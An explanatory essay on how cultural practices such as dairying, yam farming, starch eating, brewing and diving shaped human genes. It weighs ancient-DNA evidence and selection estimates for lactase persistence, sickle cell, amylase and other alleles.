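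These figures give the share of pots with fat residue that held milk, not how much milk people drank. Fat residue from cheese-making looks like residue from fresh milk, although cheese contains much less lactose. The test also does not detect mare's milk.

The allele appears much later. Most, if not all, early farmers lacked it. The earliest known carrier lived around 4700–4600 BC, and the allele was not common enough to appear regularly until about 2000 BC. The date of the earliest known carrier shows only that the mutation had happened by then, and one new skeleton can change it. In 2020, Ségurel and colleagues, in *Why and when was lactase persistence selected for?*, dated the earliest known carrier to 5,950 years ago, six or seven centuries later than the current date.

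A battlefield provides an unusually good sample from the Bronze Age. Around 1200 BC, a large number of people died fighting beside the Tollense, a river in northeast Germany. Burger, Link and colleagues (2020), in *Low Prevalence of Lactase Persistence in Bronze Age Europe*, recovered usable DNA from 14 of them. None were close relatives, they seem to have come from a single population, and they may all have died on the same day. Only 2 of the 26 gene copies that the team could read were the persistence allele. They compared this with other sites:

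| Site | Approximate date | People | Allele's share of gene copies (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mokrin, Serbia | 2000 BC | 18 | 5% (0–15%) |
| Prague | 2000 BC | 14 | 10% (3–23%) |
| Tollense, Germany | 1200 BC | 14 | 7% (1–24%) |
| Lichtenstein Cave, Germany | 900 BC | 34 | 29% (20–42%) |
| Kivutkalns, Latvia | 700 BC | 8 | 58% (36–77%) |
| Bavaria | AD 500 | 21 | 52% (40–65%) |
| Szólád, Hungary (northern ancestry only) | AD 500 | 13 | 73% (57–86%) |

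The rise shown in the table cannot be the history of a single population. For the allele to go from 7 to 58 per cent in the 600 years between Tollense and Kivutkalns, each copy would have needed an advantage of about 13 per cent per generation. Probably either the allele was already more common in the eastern Baltic, or the eight Latvians happened to include many carriers. The samples from Mokrin and the Lichtenstein Cave also include many close relatives, so they provide less evidence than their sizes suggest.

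By about AD 1200, 72 per cent of people in Germany were lactase persistent, according to *Ancient DNA Analysis Reveals High Frequency of European Lactase Persistence Allele*. The figure for Germany and Austria today is 71 to 80 per cent. Because one copy of the persistence allele is enough, 72 per cent of people corresponds to an allele frequency of only about 47 per cent, close to the Bavarian figure from seven centuries earlier.

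Some of the rise could have come from migration. Herders from the steppe north of the Black and Caspian Seas began moving into Europe about 5,000 years ago, and an earlier team had estimated the allele's frequency on the steppe at one quarter. That team had filled gaps in damaged ancient genomes by comparing them with modern ones, which is risky where strong selection has since changed the DNA. Burger and colleagues tested directly for the allele in 37 people from eastern Europe and the steppe and found no copies. They found one copy in published data from 92 others from the steppe or the Corded Ware culture of central and northeastern Europe.

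Migrants therefore probably didn't bring the allele into Europe at high frequency, though a few may have carried it. Ségurel and colleagues think steppe peoples may have helped spread it across Eurasia, since it appeared in Central Asia about 3,700 years ago. Over the last 3,000 years it has averaged 31 per cent in Europe and 6 per cent in Central Asia, so its frequency seems to have depended more on what happened after it arrived than on who brought it.

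### Did more milk mean stronger selection?

If the amount of milk people used determined the strength of selection, the lactase persistence allele should have spread fastest where and when people used the most milk. Evershed and colleagues tested this with DNA from about 1,770 ancient people in Europe and Asia. Of the 3,057 gene copies in their data, 98 were the persistence allele.

They began with the S-shaped curve that an allele follows under constant selection. Across all regions together, the best-fitting selection coefficients were 1.1 to 1.7 per cent per 28-year generation. The regional ranges were wider:

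- British Isles: 1 to 6.3 per cent
- Baltic: 1.2 to 3.9 per cent
- Rhine and Danube: 0.6 to 2.5 per cent
- Mediterranean Europe: 0.7 to 2.1 per cent
- Central Asia: 0.4 to 1.8 per cent
- Southwest Asia: 0.2 to 3.3 per cent

Any value between 1.2 and 1.8 per cent falls inside all six ranges. These fits therefore provide little evidence that selection differed between regions, even though the allele's frequency is now 75 per cent in the British Isles and 5 per cent in southwest Asia. The British range is based on nine ancient copies of the allele and the southwest Asian range on three.

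Next, the team let the strength of selection rise and fall with the share of residues that came from milk at each place and time, and calculated the probability of the observed DNA under this model. Milk use explained changes in the allele's frequency no better than constant selection did. The team had already checked with simulated data that the method could detect a link despite moderate noise.

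Milk use was widespread from the beginning among people who almost all lacked the allele, and it stayed widespread for thousands of years. This is hard to reconcile with the usual account, in which milk drinking and the allele promoted each other from small beginnings. European dairying evidently didn't need the allele to persist, although milk drinking sometimes did in the joint models. This may be because people who couldn't digest fresh milk still got plenty of nourishment from cheese and yoghurt.

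Evershed and colleagues conclude that the amount of milk people used did not determine the strength of selection, not that milk was irrelevant. But milk residues in pots don't show whether people drank the milk fresh or made it into cheese, which contains less lactose. If some regions fermented most of their milk and others drank it fresh, the residues would miss an important difference in lactose intake, and the error would be systematic rather than random.

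The team also analysed modern data from UK Biobank, a health study that recruited about 500,000 British volunteers aged 37 to 73 between 2006 and 2010. Among about 337,000 unrelated participants of similar ancestry, 92 per cent of those without the allele mainly used fresh cow's milk, compared with 93 per cent of those with it. The question was about the type of milk, so even a little in tea counted. The allele had almost no association with death rates, parents' age at death or number of children. Its carriers were very slightly heavier for their height.

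A study this large could have detected a modern fertility advantage of the size we are discussing. For the number of children a man had fathered, the upper end of the 95 per cent interval was about 0.01 standard deviations per copy of the allele. If British men of that generation had 1.8 children on average, with a standard deviation of 1.2, each copy could increase that number by at most about 1 per cent. But the volunteers had all survived to middle age in a rich country with clean water, so the study provides little evidence about whether milk once killed children who couldn't digest it.

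### Famine, infection and sunlight

Milk does little harm to healthy adults who lack the lactase persistence allele, which makes the strong natural selection for the allele hard to explain. Evershed and colleagues propose that milk was more harmful to such people in circumstances that are now rare in Europe.

Under the proposed *crisis mechanism*, selection for lactase persistence was strongest during famines. When crops failed, people would have used up their other food and turned to fresh milk, including those who normally ate it as cheese. Milk can cause diarrhoea in people without lactase persistence, which is a nuisance to a well-fed person but can kill someone who is severely malnourished. Selection would therefore have been strong for a few years and then nearly absent. An advantage of 15 per cent in one generation out of ten raises an allele's frequency about as much as a steady advantage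 of 1.4 per cent, so a modest average could include short periods of much stronger selection.

The *chronic mechanism* involves infection. Farmers lived close together and close to their animals, so they caught more diseases, many of which cause diarrhoea. Drinking milk they could not digest would have made them lose more fluid. Evershed and colleagues suspect that older children were the main victims. As the allele spread, deaths between the ages of 5 and 18 became more common relative to deaths between 2 and 5.

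To test these ideas, the researchers derived proxies for hunger and disease from a database of more than 110,000 radiocarbon dates from over 27,000 sites, assuming that more people leave more datable remains. Population fluctuations around the long-term trend served as the proxy for food shortages, and settlement density as the proxy for infection. The allele data were 689 times more probable if selection followed population fluctuations than if it was constant, and 284 times more probable if it followed settlement density.

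Those large ratios don't show that either mechanism was at work. Constant selection may be a poor description of what happened, in which case quite a few variables could fit the data better. Settlement density tended to rise over time, so it would also fit well if the real cause were something else that grew, such as trade or herd size. Population crashes could have changed the allele's frequency even if milk played no part, if survivors or newcomers who happened to carry it resettled the empty land. Both measures also come from the same radiocarbon dates, which partly reflect where archaeologists have chosen to dig.

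The results also do not show which mechanism mattered more. The data are only about 2.4 times more probable under population fluctuations than under settlement density, and both mechanisms could have operated at once. In a further test using animal bones, the allele data were 34 times more probable if selection followed the proportion of wild animals that people ate. This could be a sign of famine, since people hunt when farming fails, or of infection, since wild animals carry a greater variety of diseases. But if people caught most of their diseases from livestock, this result would count against the chronic mechanism.

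There is a little independent evidence for infection. Burger and colleagues tested more than 400 other variants with known or suspected effects on the body for signs of selection since the Tollense battle. Only two stood out. People nearly always inherit one of them with the lactase allele, and the other lies in a group of genes that help the immune system recognise microbes.

The best-known older explanation is the calcium hypothesis, which Gebhard Flatz and Hans Werner Rotthauwe proposed in 1973. The skin needs sunlight to make vitamin D, which the body needs to absorb calcium. Milk's calcium would therefore have been especially valuable in the north, where people could not get enough sun. The hypothesis fits the modern map of persistence well, but it doesn't explain why selection was also strong among herders in sunny places such as Africa and the Middle East, where milk may have been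 useful as a relatively clean drink.

Itan and colleagues tested the calcium hypothesis indirectly by simulating the spread of farming with the same selection on dairying farmers everywhere. If northerners had needed milk more, the simulations should have produced fewer carriers in the north than are observed. Instead, they tended to produce too many there and too few in the south, so adding a northern advantage would have made the fit worse. The allele could have become most common in the north simply because farmers who carried it were expanding in that direction.

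Evershed and colleagues found more support for the calcium hypothesis, since selection that varied with sunlight explained the ancient DNA better than constant selection did. But they point out that sunlight is closely correlated with latitude, so the route by which the allele spread could also explain the match. In UK Biobank, the allele made no meaningful difference to vitamin D levels or bone density, although modern Britons have many other sources of calcium. The calcium hypothesis could be right for part of Europe, but it seems unlikely to be the main explanation.

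### Why the estimates of selection differ

Published selection coefficients for the same lactase persistence allele range from zero in parts of southern Europe to 19 per cent. Much of the disagreement arises because studies measure different things.

The high estimate from Itan and colleagues, 5.2 to 15.9 per cent with a most likely value of 9.5, applies only to dairying farmers. Their simulated Europe also contained hunter-gatherers and farmers without dairy animals, who gained nothing from the allele. If a third of the population kept dairy animals, an advantage of 9.5 per cent among them would average about 3 per cent overall. In the simulations that best matched modern allele frequencies at 12 places and the arrival of farming at 11, selection began about 7,400 years ago between the central Balkans and central Europe. This date depends heavily on when dairying farmers arrived in the simulation.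 The place now looks a little less convincing because it borders the region where Evershed and colleagues found the least milk outside Greece.

Burger and colleagues compared the Tollense dead with a modern sample in which 144 of 192 gene copies were the persistence allele. They estimated a selection coefficient of about 6 per cent over the intervening 130 generations. In their main model, each copy adds the same amount and *s* is the advantage of having two, so one copy is worth about 3 per cent. The single-allele formula, which counts *s* per copy, gives 2.8 per cent from the same numbers. (They also got about 6 per cent when they treated the allele as dominant, in which case one copy brings the whole benefit.)

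The estimate also depends on the modern sample, which consists of people from Utah with northern and western European ancestry. The allele is more common among them than in Germany. If we instead use a German frequency of 50 per cent, the estimated advantage falls from 2.8 to 1.9 per cent per copy. The small number of ancient copies adds even more uncertainty. With the Utah sample, the estimated advantage is about 4.5 per cent per copy if the true Tollense frequency was 1 per cent, and less than 2 per cent if it was 24 per cent.

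In *Modeling the spatiotemporal spread of beneficial alleles using ancient genomes*, Muktupavela, Petr and colleagues (2022) modelled the allele as spreading geographically while also becoming more common in each place. They fitted the model to data from 1,332 ancient people and a much larger modern sample, and allowed the strength of selection to change once, 5,000 years ago. For the later period, they estimated a selective advantage of 2.6 or 3.3 per cent per copy, depending on the allele's assumed age. These estimates agree well with Burger and colleagues' once both are on the same scale.

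For the earlier period, the estimate of selection depends heavily on the assumed age of the allele. Estimated selection before 5,000 years ago is 2.9 per cent if the allele is 20,106 years old, but 9.9 per cent if it is 7,441 years old, because in the model a new allele then has to reach several parts of eastern Europe quickly. Muktupavela and colleagues warn that they had few genomes from this period. I would not read the 9.9 per cent as evidence that early dairy farmers were under exceptional pressure.

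| Estimate | People and period | Reported *s* | What *s* measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itan and colleagues | Dairying farmers, from about 7,400 years ago | 5.2–15.9% | Advantage among dairying farmers only |
| Burger and colleagues | Tollense to modern northern and western Europeans, 3,200 years | About 6% | Advantage of two copies in the main model |
| Muktupavela and colleagues | West Eurasia, before 5,000 years ago | 2.9% or 9.9% | Advantage of each copy |
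| Muktupavela and colleagues | West Eurasia, since 5,000 years ago | 2.6% or 3.3% | Advantage of each copy |
| Evershed and colleagues | Europe and western and central Asia, whole period | 1.1–1.7% | Constant rate per 28-year generation |

The estimate from Evershed and colleagues is the lowest, largely because they combined places where the allele became very common with places where it hardly spread and assumed that selection was equally strong in every century.

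Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, also assume constant selection in a genome-wide scan. They count time in units of two generations, so their coefficients, like the main one from Burger and colleagues, have to be halved to give the advantage per copy. Lactase is not among the 36 variants they discuss individually. Among the variants with the clearest evidence of selection, the median coefficient was 0.86 per cent. On the same scale, the Tollense estimate is about seven times as large, and the lower estimate based on modern Germans is more than four times as large.

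### What the lag consisted of

The lactase persistence allele became reasonably common in Europe at least 4,000 years after the first pots with milk residues in Anatolia. The delay could have occurred because the mutation arose late, because selection was weak, or because selection became strong only later.

Waiting for the mutation to arise can explain less than half of the lag between the first use of milk and the spread of lactase persistence. Someone carried the allele by 4600 BC, at most about 2,400 years after the first milk residues. There may have been no wait at all, since the older of the two mutation ages used by Muktupavela and colleagues would place it thousands of years before farming. The allele still had to reach each dairying population, however, which may have taken a long time.

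Weak selection is a poor explanation for the lag in northern and central Europe, at least after the Bronze Age. An advantage of 2 or 3 per cent per copy is high for human evolution. But Burger and colleagues stress that an allele under selection this strong can still stay rare for a long time. Suppose that dairy farmers reached central Europe in 5500 BC and that selection was constant from then on. To reach a frequency of 7 per cent by the Tollense battle, the allele must have started at about 1 in 130 if its advantage was 1.5 per cent per copy, or about 1 in 1,200 if it was 3 per cent. Neither starting frequency is implausible, and in both cases the lag needs no special cause.

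Constant selection did much worse than the alternatives in tests by Evershed and colleagues, which supports the view that the pressure came late. The German figures also suggest that selection varied. If the Bavarians of AD 500 descended from people like the Tollense dead, the allele rose from 7 to 52 per cent in about 1,700 years, which requires an advantage of more than 4 per cent per copy. It has hardly changed since. Burger and colleagues rightly say that this does not rule out continuing selection, because a dominant allele rises more slowly once it is common, but the slowdown would have to be very sharp. If carriers had kept a 6 per cent advantage after AD 500, about three-quarters of German gene copies would now be the persistence allele, even allowing for dominance, but the actual figure is around half. The samples are small and people moved a great deal, so the comparison is only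 suggestive, but it fits a pressure that was intense for a while and then eased.

Mainz University's *Lactose tolerance spread throughout Europe in only a few thousand years* (2020) presented the Tollense findings as evidence that lactase persistence spread quickly, and the spread was fast for a genetic change. If famine and disease drove selection, much of the delay after dairying began came before those conditions were severe enough to make the allele valuable. Measuring from the first milking would then overstate how slowly genes respond.

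Burger and colleagues recommend focusing future research on the period from 4,000 to 1,500 years ago, when the allele spread fastest, which should help show what drove selection. To explain the delay, geneticists also need more DNA from the first dairy farmers. A sample of 300 gene copies from central Europe around 5500 BC would have a 90% chance of including the allele if its frequency was 1 in 130, but only about a 20% chance if it was 1 in 1,200.

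## Other peoples and other genes: comparisons and genome scans

Europe has the best-dated case of genetic change following a cultural practice, but it is only one case, and the long delay there may have had local causes. Herders in Africa, Arabia and Central Asia also came to depend on milk, but not all of them evolved the same genetic response.

### Milk outside Europe

At least five different mutations keep the lactase gene switched on in adults. All five lie within about 100 letters of one another, in a stretch of DNA that controls the gene. Liebert, López and colleagues (2017), in *World-wide distributions of lactase persistence alleles and the complex effects of recombination*, sequenced this stretch in 2,056 people from 52 populations and combined the results with earlier surveys of Africa. The European allele also occurs across western and southern Asia. Another makes up 9 per cent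 of gene copies in their Middle Eastern samples, and the remaining three occur mainly in Africa. Each of the five usually has a different set of neighbouring variants, so they must have arisen separately.

Liebert and colleagues also looked for signs of recent selection. Paired chromosomes swap pieces in every generation, so the stretch of DNA that people inherit along with an allele gets shorter over time. If a common allele still has a long shared stretch around it, it probably became common quickly. All five persistence alleles have longer stretches than comparable chromosomes without them. But the team also found a fairly long stretch around a version of the region with no known persistence allele. They showed that chromosomes rarely swap pieces in this region in anyone, so length alone makes the evidence for selection on lactase look stronger than it is.

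The repeated origins are better evidence. Five separate mutations with the same effect, all common mainly where people have kept dairy animals, would be a remarkable coincidence if milk had nothing to do with it. The starting delay should also be shorter if any of the five will do, because a population should wait about a fifth as long for the first of them as for a particular one.

Mongolian and Kazakh herders are the main exception to the link between dairying and lactase persistence. Mongols get about 35 per cent of their energy from dairy food in summer, and people in northern Kazakhstan were drinking mare's milk 5,500 years ago. Yet only 12 to 30 per cent of Mongol and Kazakh herders can digest lactose as adults. For *Why and when was lactase persistence selected for*, Ségurel and colleagues collected genetic data on 963 people from 30 Central Asian populations. About 12 per cent of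 herders had the persistence allele, compared with 17.5 per cent of farmers, who rely less on their animals.

These herders had the mutation, but it has stayed near 5 per cent of gene copies in Central Asia since the Iron Age. Ségurel and colleagues calculate that a selection coefficient of 4 per cent over the last 3,000 years would have raised it to 51 per cent. *Genetic aspects of lactase deficiency in indigenous populations of Siberia* (Malyarchuk 2024) gives a higher modern figure for Central Asia, 13 per cent of copies, but a rise from 5 to 13 per cent in 3,000 years would require an advantage of only about 1 per cent per copy. The figure for the herders themselves implies an advantage closer to 0.2 per cent.

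The most likely reason is that Central Asian herders traditionally don't drink raw milk. They heat it and add a little to tea, or turn it into yoghurt, curd, butter and a mildly alcoholic drink that Mongolians call airag. Bacteria and yeasts feed on the lactose and produce lactic acid and alcohol. Mare's milk begins with 6.6 grams of lactose per 100 grams, compared with 4.7 in cow's milk, and fermented milk keeps between 0.2 and 4 grams. The lactose left in yoghurt or kefir also causes symptoms 60 to 80 per cent milder than the same amount in fresh milk, probably because the live bacteria go on digesting it in the gut. Someone without the allele still gets no sugar from that lactose, but does get the fat, protein and calcium.

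Gut bacteria may also help people digest lactose. *Dietary Nutrition, Gut Microbiota, and Health Status Across Geographically Diverse Populations* reports that lactic acid bacteria and *Bifidobacterium*, which can break down lactose, are common in both nomadic and urban Mongolians. *Distinctive Patterns of Gut Bifidobacterium Diversity in Mongolian Adults* links *Bifidobacterium* to fermented dairy food. This could be an adaptation to milk, or it could simply result from swallowing a lot of live bacteria. *Lifestyle and the presence of helminths is associated with gut microbiome composition* does not support the idea that gut bacteria help. It describes lactose-tolerance tests on 154 people in Cameroon, which showed no association between gut bacteria and lactase persistence.

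Fermentation seems to have removed most of the selection in Central Asia, but it doesn't always. Europeans were making cheese 7,000 years ago, and the allele still spread among them. Ségurel and colleagues note that northern Europeans and East African herders both traditionally keep cattle, which may give more milk than sheep, goats or horses, and that taste may have mattered too. A flat frequency also doesn't prove that selection was absent, because Central Asia received repeated migrations from the east, where the allele was rare, and the newcomers could have kept diluting it.

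### Sickle cell and the yam growers

The sickle-cell allele alters haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in red blood cells. One copy protects strongly against severe malaria, but two copies cause sickle-cell anaemia, which often kills in childhood without treatment.

In 1958 the anthropologist Frank Livingstone proposed that West African farmers had helped to spread malaria by clearing forest for crops such as yams. Clearing lets sunlight reach standing pools, where the mosquitoes that carry malaria prefer to breed. More malaria then favours the sickle-cell allele. Later writers added that yam growers who speak Kwa languages carry the allele more often than neighbours who do not clear forest, and the case became, like dairying, a standard example of gene–culture coevolution.

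Nobody seriously doubts that selection acts on this allele, and it is among the strongest known in people. Suppose that, compared with people who have one copy, those with none leave 10 per cent fewer children and those with two leave 80 per cent fewer. The allele then spreads until the losses balance, at 0.1/(0.1 + 0.8), or 11 per cent of gene copies. Starting from one copy in 10,000, it gets halfway there in about 70 generations, or just under 2,000 years. Once it reaches 11 per cent, it stays there for as long as malaria persists. Geneticists can therefore learn almost nothing about the allele's age from its frequency today, and have to date it from the surrounding DNA.

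Esoh and Wonkam (2021), in *Evolutionary history of sickle-cell mutation*, review two recent attempts to date the mutation. Both found that it arose only once, in Africa, but one dates it to about 7,300 years ago and the other to about 22,000. Neither estimate is quite satisfactory. The first assumes that people with two copies never have children. The second treats the allele's average frequency, 8.3 per cent, as its equilibrium frequency, which is nearer 11 per cent. Esoh and Wonkam argue that correcting the frequency would make the allele older still.

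According to Institut Pasteur's *New research suggests earlier emergence of malaria in Africa* (2019), the second estimate drew on 479 people from 13 sub-Saharan populations, and farming became the main livelihood in Central Africa only 4,000 to 5,000 years ago. Both dates are therefore too early for yams to have started the process. (A far younger estimate, 1,440 years, appears in *Resistance to malaria in humans*. It rests on samples from eastern Senegal that all share one genetic background, so it may date the allele's arrival there.)

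In *Malaria shaped human spatial organization for the past 74 thousand years*, Colucci, Leonardi and colleagues (2026) worked out which climates the main malaria-carrying mosquito species live in today, projected those ranges back in time, and combined them into an index of how easily malaria could have persisted in each place. They compared this index with a separate reconstruction, based on archaeological sites, of where hunter-gatherers could live. Until about 14,000 years ago, high-risk areas hardly overlapped with the areas where hunter-gatherers could live. The high-risk area was largest around 13,000 years ago, some 5,000 years before farming began in the region, and by then people were moving into malarial areas, especially in West Africa.

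The index shows where malaria could have lasted if it was present, but not whether it was present. Both maps also use the same climate data, so people and mosquitoes may simply have favoured different weather. The match with the sickle-cell allele is weaker evidence than it seems, because Colucci and colleagues used the older of the two genetic estimates of the allele's age. Andrea Manica, one of the team, says in The Public's Radio's *how mosquitoes and malaria helped shaped the whereabouts of early humankind* that they can't tell whether people avoided the malarial areas or went there and died.

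Farming may still have made malaria worse. Esoh and Wonkam describe a rapid expansion of the malaria parasite after a bottleneck 5,000 to 6,000 years ago, with more virulent strains emerging around the time farming spread. Rainforest hunter-gatherers acquired the sickle-cell allele from farmers only in the last few thousand years. Clearing land for yams could well have raised the allele's frequency in some places, but it cannot explain why the allele exists.

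A second haemoglobin allele, called C, shows that sickle cell is a crude defence against malaria. Two copies of C protect better than one copy of either allele, without causing severe anaemia. C makes up more than 15 per cent of copies of the gene in Burkina Faso, northern Ghana and southern Mali, and Esoh and Wonkam expect it eventually to replace the sickle-cell allele where malaria persists. But C spreads more slowly because the sickle-cell allele brings a larger immediate benefit. The sickle-cell allele therefore became common first, and C has still not replaced it after thousands of years.

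### Starch and extra copies of a gene

Amylase is the enzyme that breaks starch into sugars. People have three kinds of amylase gene, one active in the salivary glands (*AMY1*) and two in the pancreas, and the number of copies of each varies from person to person. In *Recurrent evolution and selection shape structural diversity at the amylase locus*, Bolognini, Halgren and colleagues (2024) found that people in a worldwide sample had from 2 to 20 copies of *AMY1*. Among 33 populations with known traditional diets, farmers had more copies than people who lived by hunting, fishing or herding.

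The first extra copies of *AMY1* are far too old for farming to have produced them. Every arrangement of the genes that Bolognini and colleagues found in living people descends from one that already had three copies of *AMY1* about 279,000 years ago. *Effects of salivary amylase gene copy number on metabolic health* puts the original duplication between 800,000 and 200,000 years ago. An earlier study of 480 genomes, *Selective sweep on human amylase genes postdates the split with Neanderthals*, had already argued that selection spread multiple copies through early humans long before farming.

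Farming may have favoured gene versions that already existed. Bolognini and colleagues examined 533 ancient genomes from western Eurasia and confidently reconstructed the gene arrangement in 288. The share of arrangements with extra copies rose from about 12 per cent to 86 per cent over the last 12,000 years. Three statistical methods gave average selection coefficients of 2.2, 2.7 and 1.75 per cent. The last method allowed for migration and mixture, and dated the start of selection to about 9,000 years ago.

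A steady rise from 12 to 86 per cent over 12,000 years requires an advantage of only 0.9 per cent per copy of the arrangement, so the published coefficients probably describe people who carry two copies, as some of the lactase figures do. The timing is also a little awkward, because the method that lets selection vary puts its peak between 12,000 and 9,000 years ago, when people were farming in southwest Asia but not yet in Europe, where most of the sampled skeletons come from. Few genomes are that old, so the peak may be unreliable.

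Some foragers also have many copies of *AMY1*, which further complicates the link with farming. *High-coverage ancient genomes reveal divergent population histories and prehistoric starch-related genetic variation* (Ishiya, Mizuno and colleagues, 2026) reports the genome of a woman who lived in Japan more than 8,000 years ago, long before rice farming. She had about nine copies, nearly as many as the ten in a man from the rice-growing period. She is only one person, but her people left many nuts at the site. The Hadza of Tanzania, hunter-gatherers who dig up starchy tubers, also have many copies, according to *Unlocking Ethiopia's genomic landscape and its global significance*. If diet is the cause, eating starch is what matters, whether or not people farmed it.

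A population that needed more amylase would hardly have had to wait for a suitable mutation, because such mutations are common. *Human and bacterial genetic variation shape oral microbiomes and health* estimates that the number of *AMY1* copies changes about once in every 1,600 times a parent passes the region on. A particular single-letter mutation, like those behind lactase persistence, is many thousands of times rarer. The benefit of extra copies is less clear. Researchers dispute their reported links with body weight and diabetes, and people with more copies tend to have more tooth decay.

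### Alcohol, plant oils, diving and drought

The gene *ADH1B* makes an enzyme that starts the breakdown of alcohol. One version works much faster than the usual one, so a toxic by-product builds up and drinking becomes unpleasant. People who carry it are less likely to become alcoholics. It is very common in East Asia, where Yi Peng and colleagues argued in 2010 that it spread with rice farming and the rice wine that followed. The match between the allele and old rice-growing sites might only mean that farmers carried it as they migrated. But Akbari and colleagues have since found selection for a protective *ADH1B* allele in western Eurasia, where people did not make rice wine, with a coefficient of 2.3 per cent, or about 1.15 per cent per copy, so selection is hard to doubt. The benefit is unknown, because the risk of alcoholism in a modern health survey is a poor guide to how drinking affected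 Bronze Age villagers.

The *FADS* genes convert the short fatty acids in plant oils into the longer ones the body needs, which meat and fish supply directly. A more active version should therefore help people who live mostly on crops. In 2018 Sara Mathieson and Iain Mathieson traced this version through ancient DNA and found that almost all Europeans lacked it until farmers brought it in about 8,500 years ago. It was not under strong selection among those farmers, but came under it much later, perhaps as late as the Bronze Age. Matteo Fumagalli and colleagues had earlier found selection at the same genes among Inuit in Greenland, whose traditional diet is rich in fish and sea mammals, but there it favored variants that do less of the conversion. These opposite results in opposite diets support the link with food, but they don't explain the delay in Europe.

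The Bajau of Southeast Asia have lived off the sea for centuries and can dive to about 70 metres on one breath. The spleen contracts during a dive and releases oxygen-rich red blood cells. When Melissa Ilardo and colleagues measured spleens by ultrasound in 2018, those of the Bajau were about 50 per cent larger than those of their farming neighbours, the Saluan. Bajau who did not dive also had large spleens, which suggests inheritance more than training. The team traced part of the difference to a variant near the gene *PDE10A*, which affects thyroid hormone levels, but they measured only a few dozen people in each group. Written records of sea nomads also go back only about 1,000 years, or 36 generations. A 1 per cent advantage would raise an allele only from 5 to 7 per cent in that time, so either the diving is much older than the records or the advantage was much greater.

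The Turkana herd livestock in the dry northwest of Kenya and traditionally live mostly on milk, meat and blood. In 2025 Amanda Lea and colleagues reported signs of selection in eight regions of the genome, from a study of 367 Turkana and neighbouring people. The clearest sign was near *STC1*, a gene that is active in the kidneys and seems to help the body save water. They date the adaptation to roughly 5,000 years ago, when the region was drying out. Drought would favour such a gene even in people who did not herd, so the Turkana diet may not have caused the selection. Culture still played some part, because herding let people stay in the desert.

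No series of ancient genomes exists for the Bajau or the Turkana, and without one, it is hard to tell an old allele under weak selection from a young allele under strong selection. *Resistance to malaria in humans* lists two estimates for one African allele that protects against malaria: an age of 6,360 years with a selection coefficient of 4.4 per cent, and an age of 1,000 years with a coefficient of 25 per cent.

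The table grades two claims separately, since good evidence that an allele spread by selection may say little about why.

| Practice and gene | Dating | Strength of selection | Main doubt | Was there selection? | Did the practice cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dairying; five lactase alleles | European allele common only after 2000 BC | Mostly 1–3% per copy in Europe; little in Central Asia | Why fermented milk was not enough everywhere | Very strong evidence | Strong evidence |
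| Clearing forest for yams; sickle cell | Mutation at least 7,300 years old, perhaps over 22,000 | About 10% for one copy | Malaria came before farming | Very strong evidence | Weak as an origin, fair as a local boost |
| Starchy crops; amylase | First duplication over 279,000 years ago; recent rise within 12,000 | About 1% per copy | Some foragers have as many copies | Good evidence | Fair evidence |
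| Brewing; *ADH1B* | Last 10,000 years | About 1% per copy in western Eurasia | Nobody knows what the benefit was | Strong evidence | Fair evidence |
| Plant-based diets; *FADS* | Reached Europe 8,500 years ago, strongly favoured later | Weak in the first farmers | Selection came long after the diet | Strong evidence | Fair evidence |
| Diving; *PDE10A* | Unknown | Known only from modern DNA | Small samples, short recorded history | Fair evidence | Fair evidence |
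| Desert herding; *STC1* | About 5,000 years ago | Known only from modern DNA | Drought may be the real cause | Good evidence | Fair evidence |

### Searching the whole genome

Famous cases are a poor sample for judging how genes generally respond, because people went looking for them. A genome scan tests every variant it can, whether or not anyone has a hypothesis about it. Akbari and colleagues ran by far the largest such scan of ancient DNA. They analysed 15,836 ancient people from western Eurasia, 10,016 of them with new data, who lived over a span of 18,000 years. They added 6,438 modern people and tested 9.7 million variants.

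The main difficulty is distinguishing selection from migration. To do this, the team measured how closely every person was related to every other. For each variant, they predicted its frequency from these relationships, then tested whether knowing when people lived improved the prediction. If later people carry an allele more often than earlier people of similar ancestry, and this holds in Britain, the Balkans and Anatolia, selection can explain the pattern more easily than migration can. The model adds a term for relatedness to the one-allele formula.

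They then had to decide how strong a trend must be to count as evidence of selection. The usual statistical cut-off would have let through far too many variants, because the raw scores were much too high across the genome, so they calibrated the test against UK Biobank. Variants that selection has favoured ought to affect the body more often than random ones do. As the team raised the cut-off, the share of variants linked to some modern trait increased, then levelled off at about five times the share for random variants. They set the threshold there, reasoning that the share would have kept rising if a higher cut-off were still removing false positives. Simulated populations showed the same pattern, and the team estimates that more than 99 per cent of the variants above the threshold have really been under selection.

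This left 479 separate places in the genome with clear evidence of selection. The largest earlier scan of this kind had found 21. A looser threshold, at which half the signals should be false, gives 7,689 places outside the main immune region, implying at least 3,800 real ones. Of 38 places outside that region that previous scans had reported as significant, only 18 passed. The others failed mostly because the older methods had not fully corrected for migration. This is a reason for caution about signals from a single modern population, such as the Bajau.

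The median selection coefficient at the 479 places was 0.86 per cent, or 0.43 per cent per copy on the scale used for lactase. At that rate, an allele that starts at 10 per cent reaches only 33 per cent after 10,000 years, and one that starts at 1 per cent reaches about 4 per cent. Directional selection, which consistently favours one allele, accounted for 2.16 per cent of all the change in allele frequencies. The rest came from drift, migration and fluctuating selection pressures. That small share is compatible with selection on thousands of variants because allele frequencies changed so much over this period.

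Disease seems to have mattered more than food. Selected variants were three to eight times as likely as comparable random ones to affect blood, immunity or inflammation. Selection on these traits, and on heart and metabolic traits, became stronger in the Bronze Age. Akbari and colleagues suggest new diets, larger populations and closer contact with animals as reasons. All three are cultural changes that had mostly begun thousands of years earlier with farming, and the scan cannot separate their effects.

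The most striking example is an allele that makes people with two copies 19 times as susceptible to coeliac disease, in which gluten from wheat damages the gut. It rose from almost nothing to about 20 per cent in the last 4,000 years, long after Europeans had begun eating bread, though one would expect wheat farming to have made it rarer. The gene helps the immune system recognise microbes, so the allele probably protected people against some infection, and this benefit outweighed the harm it did to wheat eaters.

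Several alleles reversed direction:

- A variant of *TYK2* that makes people with two copies highly vulnerable to tuberculosis rose from about zero to 9 per cent between 9,000 and 3,000 years ago. It has since fallen to 3 per cent.
- The main genetic risk factor for multiple sclerosis rose from about zero to 16 per cent between 6,000 and 2,000 years ago, and selection has worked against it since.
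- An *HFE* variant that causes iron overload rose from 1 to 5 per cent between 5,000 and 2,000 years ago and is now at about 4 per cent. The recent fall is too small to be significant alone, but selection clearly changed after the earlier rise.

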